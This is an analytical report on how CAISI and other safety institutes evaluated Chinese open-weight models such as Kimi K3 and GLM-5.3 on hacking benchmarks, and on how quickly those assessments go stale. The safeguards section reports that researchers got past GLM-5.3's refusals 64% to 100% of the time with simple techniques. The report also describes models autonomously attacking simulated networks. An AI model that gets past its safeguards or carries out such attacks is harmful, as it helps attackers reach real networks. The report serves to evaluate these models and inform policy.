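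DeepSeek V3.1 trailed GPT-5 by an average of 13.1 points, and Kimi K2 Thinking trailed it by 8.7. That gap is a third smaller, but both Chinese models were compared with the same GPT-5 model, which OpenAI had released in August. In its findings, CAISI called GPT-5 and Opus 4, which dated from May, "older models."

Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September, so CAISI could have included it. Several more American models came out between Kimi K2 Thinking's release and CAISI's report on 12 December. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 appeared in November, and The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* also gives that month for Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 followed on 11 December, too late for the tests CAISI ran in November.

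CAISI could reach its main conclusion without testing the newer models. If Kimi K2 Thinking trailed GPT-5 at software engineering and hacking, it almost certainly trailed GPT-5's successors too. But comparisons with older models couldn't establish the size of the gap in December. On SWE-Bench Verified, Kimi K2 Thinking was 10.5 points behind Opus 4 and would have been about 23 behind Opus 4.6, which came out the following February. If Opus 4.5 scored between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, as its place in the series suggests, Kimi K2 Thinking would have trailed it by between 10.5 and about 23 points.

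The model's one win over GPT-5, on SMT 2025, might also not have held against a newer rival. The lead was 1.3 percentage points on 58 problems, which is less than one problem.

### Kimi K3 and a sudden rise in the American score

Kimi K3, the next Moonshot model CAISI evaluated, came out on 16 July 2026. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of it based on two hacking tests.

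| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | About 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks with arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome ExploitBench measures, means that the attacker can run any program on the target. Kimi K3 could get partway through many attacks but never achieved arbitrary code execution. The percentages alone don't show this, because a model that finished a third of the attacks and failed completely at the rest could also have scored 32%.

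In the simulated network attack, by contrast, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. The other nine must have averaged about 15 steps. Two American models had completed it in six and seven of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. The simulated network had no active defenders and didn't penalize a model for setting off alarms, so a real company with a security team would be a harder target.

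The American score of about 76% is surprising because the best American score in CAISI's (2026) GLM-5.2 report, completed on 8 July, was 57.2%. Either the models or the way they were measured had changed.

GLM-5.2 was tested on ExploitBench both times, and its score rose from 21.4% to 24%, which gives a rough idea of how much the measurement changed. If the same change raised every score in proportion, Mythos Preview's score would have risen from 57.2% to about 64%, and better models would account for the remaining 12 of the 19 points. This estimate is crude because a change in scoring could easily help a strong model more than a weak one.

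One possible cause is the number of tries each model gets at a task. Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* lists ExploitBench scores of 24.4 for GLM-5.2 and 32.2 for Kimi K3, which match the two institutes' figures after rounding. Z.ai describes a method that gives each model three tries at a task and counts everything it achieved in any of them. CAISI may have moved to a similar method between its July reports, though neither report gives the number of tries.

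Newer models are probably the larger cause. The same model card lists scores of 78.0 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 76.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model was in the GLM-5.2 report. Scores that high are consistent with the American result in the Kimi K3 assessment.

CAISI's comparators for GLM-5.2 were already out of date on ExploitBench when it finished its report. In the report, GLM-5.2 trailed the best American comparator by 35.8 points. On Z.ai's figures, it trailed Anthropic's Fable 5 by 53.6 points. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 on 9 June, a week before Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and a month before CAISI completed the report.

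### How far further training moved GLM

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. Both use the same base model, the network produced by the first and usually longest stage of training, on huge amounts of text. According to *GLM-5.3*, every improvement came from post-training, the later stages, which train the model on particular kinds of work.

The gains were very uneven:

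| Benchmark | What it covers | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Writing attacks | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| Terminal Bench 3.0 | Tasks on a computer's command line | 4.6 | 28.3 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Software engineering | 46.2 | 66.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Hard academic questions | 54.7 | 62.5 |
| CyberGym | Finding software flaws | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Agent tasks | 23.8 | 28.5 |

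An evaluator would have reported GLM-5.3 as a modest update if it had tested only academic questions, and as a leap if it had tested only ExploitBench. In the model card, Z.ai describes the hacking ability as "emergent" and says it grew faster than the company expected. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) instead describes it as part of a wider effort by Chinese companies to train their open-weight models for hacking tasks. If Z.ai did train on exercises like those in ExploitBench, the score might overstate how well the model attacks other software. The model also made large gains on Terminal Bench and DeepSWE, so the improvement wasn't confined to hacking.

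It's tempting to set Z.ai's 54.4% for GLM-5.3 beside the 21.4% that CAISI first measured for GLM-5.2, which gives a gain of 33 points. But 3 of those points come from changing the tester, since Z.ai's own figure for GLM-5.2 is 24.4%. Three organizations have now tested both models:

| Tester | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Tries per task for GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 24.4 | 54.4 | Three, with achievements combined |
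| CAISI | 21.4, later 24 | About 61 | Best of three |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, corrected settings | 21.0 | 52.1 | One |

Z.ai found a gain of 30 points and the Japanese institute found 31, even though they used different scaffolds and numbers of tries. That agreement is good evidence that further training more than doubled the score.

CAISI's score of about 61% comes from its September assessment of GLM-5.3. 日本時事新聞 reports it as roughly 9.8 points out of 16. The score is higher than Z.ai had claimed, even though Z.ai's way of combining three tries is at least as generous as taking the best one. A different scaffold could explain the difference. Whatever the cause, the higher score is hard to reconcile with the idea that CAISI sets up its tests to make Chinese models look weak.

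GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading American models. In the Japanese test, it achieved arbitrary code execution on seven of the 41 flaws, while those models averaged 20 in the Kimi K3 assessment. Z.ai acknowledged that the model was better at finding and confirming flaws than at exploiting them deeply, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.

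Results on safeguards can also become outdated. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious hacking requests. In their simulated tests of GLM-5.3, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques. The later training may have weakened the refusals, or the Anthropic team may have used more effective techniques or different requests. Running CAISI's 30 requests on GLM-5.3 would help to identify the cause. Until someone does that, GLM-5.2's fairly good result is a poor guide to GLM-5.3's safeguards.

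### Speed against completeness

With releases this close together, an assessment can be out of date within weeks. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 report on 17 July, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 then overtook Kimi K3 three weeks after the Kimi K3 assessment was published.

| Tested model | Released | Published | Days | What the evaluators covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 | Four subjects, censorship, adoption |
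| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | At most 30 | Five subjects, cost |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 | Four subjects, hijacking, safeguards |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 | Hacking |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 34 | Hacking |

Testing takes up only part of that time. CAISI finished the GLM-5.2 assessment in 22 days and published it nine days later. Narrow assessments can also be slow, as the GLM-5.3 assessment covered only hacking but took almost five times as long as the Kimi K3 assessment.

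For an open-weight model, the date when the weights become public matters more than the date of the announcement, because after the release nobody can withdraw the model or force its users to keep its safeguards. Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, so the two institutes published their warning four days before that deadline. Z.ai also held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks, but CAISI published its assessment nearly three weeks after the weights became public. CAISI had shown with Kimi K3 that it could test a model before downloading it, although this meant running fewer tests.

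The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, has called for assessments within 72 hours. Computing time wouldn't rule that out. The Japanese institute's corrected run of GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench took 74 hours and 28 minutes in total, 日本時事新聞 reports, but that averages less than two hours per task, and an evaluator can run many tasks at once. The estimated usage cost was only $679.

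Checking the results is harder to speed up. The institute's faulty first run gave GLM-5.3 a score of 3.8%, compared with 17.5% for GLM-5.2. An evaluator with a three-day deadline might have published that result without studying the logs and told governments that one of the most capable open-weight hacking models was nearly harmless. False reassurance is worse than a late report when a model's weights will soon be public.

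A deadline would be safer if it applied to a short, clearly labeled first result, with a fuller assessment to follow. UK AISI and CAISI did call their Kimi K3 assessment preliminary. They updated the page on 12 August without listing their edits there, so a reader who saved the July figures can't tell from the page whether any of them changed.

The fuller assessment had not appeared by early December. The latest model assessment on NIST's news list was the one for GLM-5.3, and the list had no assessment of Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 that covered more than hacking. CAISI's most recent published comparison of Chinese and American models in mathematics, science and software engineering was still its July report on GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had replaced in August.
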